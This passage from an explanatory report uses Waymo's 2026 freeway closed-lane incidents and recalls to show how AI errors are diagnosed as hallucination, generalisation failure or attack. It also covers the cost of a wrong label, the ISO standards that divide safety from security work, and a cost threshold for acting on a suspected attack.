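The incidents that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 are harder to diagnose because the logs are not public. Waymo described the earlier ones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The later ones appear in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

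| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated its software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents |
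| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Cars had three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California barred the driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

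#### Did the cars' evidence support the decision?

The July filing attributes the spring incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The form's box for the cause of the defect is blank.

The two explanations lead to different diagnoses. If signs and cones were in plain view and the system treated the lane as open, its decision assumed something its evidence contradicted, which meets this report's definition of hallucination. If it recognised the closure and entered anyway to avoid something else, it may have perceived the road correctly but had the wrong priorities. The diagnosis could also differ between incidents.

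Waymo could test this by replaying each episode in a simulator with the lane explicitly marked as closed. If the car then stays out, it originally failed to recognise the closure. If it still drives in, the fault is in how it weighs hazards. It is not publicly known which fault caused the November incidents.

#### Did unfamiliarity cause the error?

A generalisation failure seems likely, because closures vary a great deal and Waymo attributed the November recall to unusual circumstances. The incidents also continued after the June update, which was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, change the priorities and slow the car when it might be in such a zone. This may be because the update helped mainly with closures like those in the spring, much as KataGo's extra training helped mainly with rings like those it had trained on.

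The update may also have addressed the wrong cause, or the cars may have lacked advance notice of the closures, which would be a problem with the information supplied to them. Knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly would help, but the press accounts do not give the total. Eleven bad entries would be 11% of 100 closures but about 0.1% of 10,000. Waymo would also need to compare error rates across cone layouts, lighting conditions and types of sign.

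The highway patrol incident may need a separate diagnosis. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car might not detect this when police slow traffic on an open freeway, so the improved response may never have been triggered.

#### Did someone set out to cause it?

The available evidence suggests that these were not adversarial errors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the Route 101 closure as a genuine construction site, and the police on Interstate 280 were doing ordinary traffic control. The accounts contain no sign of tampering, and it is hard to see who would have benefited from it. Only Waymo could check whether anyone had altered its software or maps, but without evidence of interference, such tampering is a remote possibility.

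The provisional record is therefore unknown, unknown and no, which leaves the four combinations without an adversary, including an ordinary error of judgement. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is sensible because a test of both detection and response would cover all four combinations.

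### What a wrong label costs

A wrong label usually leads to a repair that leaves the fault in place:

| What happened | Wrong label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented a number | Generalisation failure | The company pays for more training invoices, although the agent could already read this one |
| The agent misread a new layout | Adversarial error | The company accuses an honest supplier and goes on misreading its invoices |
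| A fraudster planted text | Hallucination | The company tells the agent to be more careful, and the fraudster keeps the money and tries again |
| A fraudster planted text | Generalisation failure | The company retrains on similar text, and the fraudster changes the wording |

Even a correct label can be too broad to guide a repair. For example, Kim, Gal and colleagues found that correction methods based on uncertainty fix a far larger share of semantic illusions than of confabulations. A hallucination can also be a symptom of an attack that poisons the training data. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that contaminated data can cause hallucinations. The main defences they list against hallucination are human feedback and extra training data, but for poisoning they list data cleaning. A company that stops at "hallucination" could therefore spend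 months tuning a model without removing the contaminated data.

Waymo's repair of its school-bus problem may have been incomplete. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the company's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then move off too early. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had failed, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Nobody has yet established publicly whether the original diagnosis was wrong or the repair was too narrow.

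#### Who needs to know

The label also affects who hears about the error. The car industry divides the work among three international standards. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. It excludes cyberattacks, which fall under the cybersecurity engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 26262 covers broken parts and other malfunctions.

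Hallucinations and generalisation failures would normally fall under ISO 21448. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger the error, such as an unusual arrangement of cones, and then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. On the present evidence, the Waymo closures also fall under this standard. Under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attacks, engineers look for the attacker's way in, assess what else the attacker could reach and respond to the incident. If they treat an attack as a performance problem, there is a risk that nobody will close the way in or warn other operators.

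A stop sign with stickers on it could belong under both standards. The car has the same weakness in its vision, and so a performance problem, whether a child put the stickers there for fun or someone designed them to fool the car, but in the second case there is also an attacker to deal with. While the third answer, about intent, is unknown, the safety and security teams should both receive the report.

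#### How sure to be before acting

A company does not need the same certainty for every response. Suppose a response saves an amount *B* if there was an attack and costs an amount *C* if there was not. It is worthwhile on average when the probability of an attack is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If holding a suspicious payment for a day costs €50 and could save €20,000, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.25%. Even a weak alarm that leaves a 1% chance justifies the delay. But if falsely accusing the supplier of fraud would cost a contract worth €100,000 and a correct accusation would recover €20,000, the company should be at least 83% sure before making one. At 16%, it should hold the payment and call the supplier on a number from its own records, without accusing anyone.
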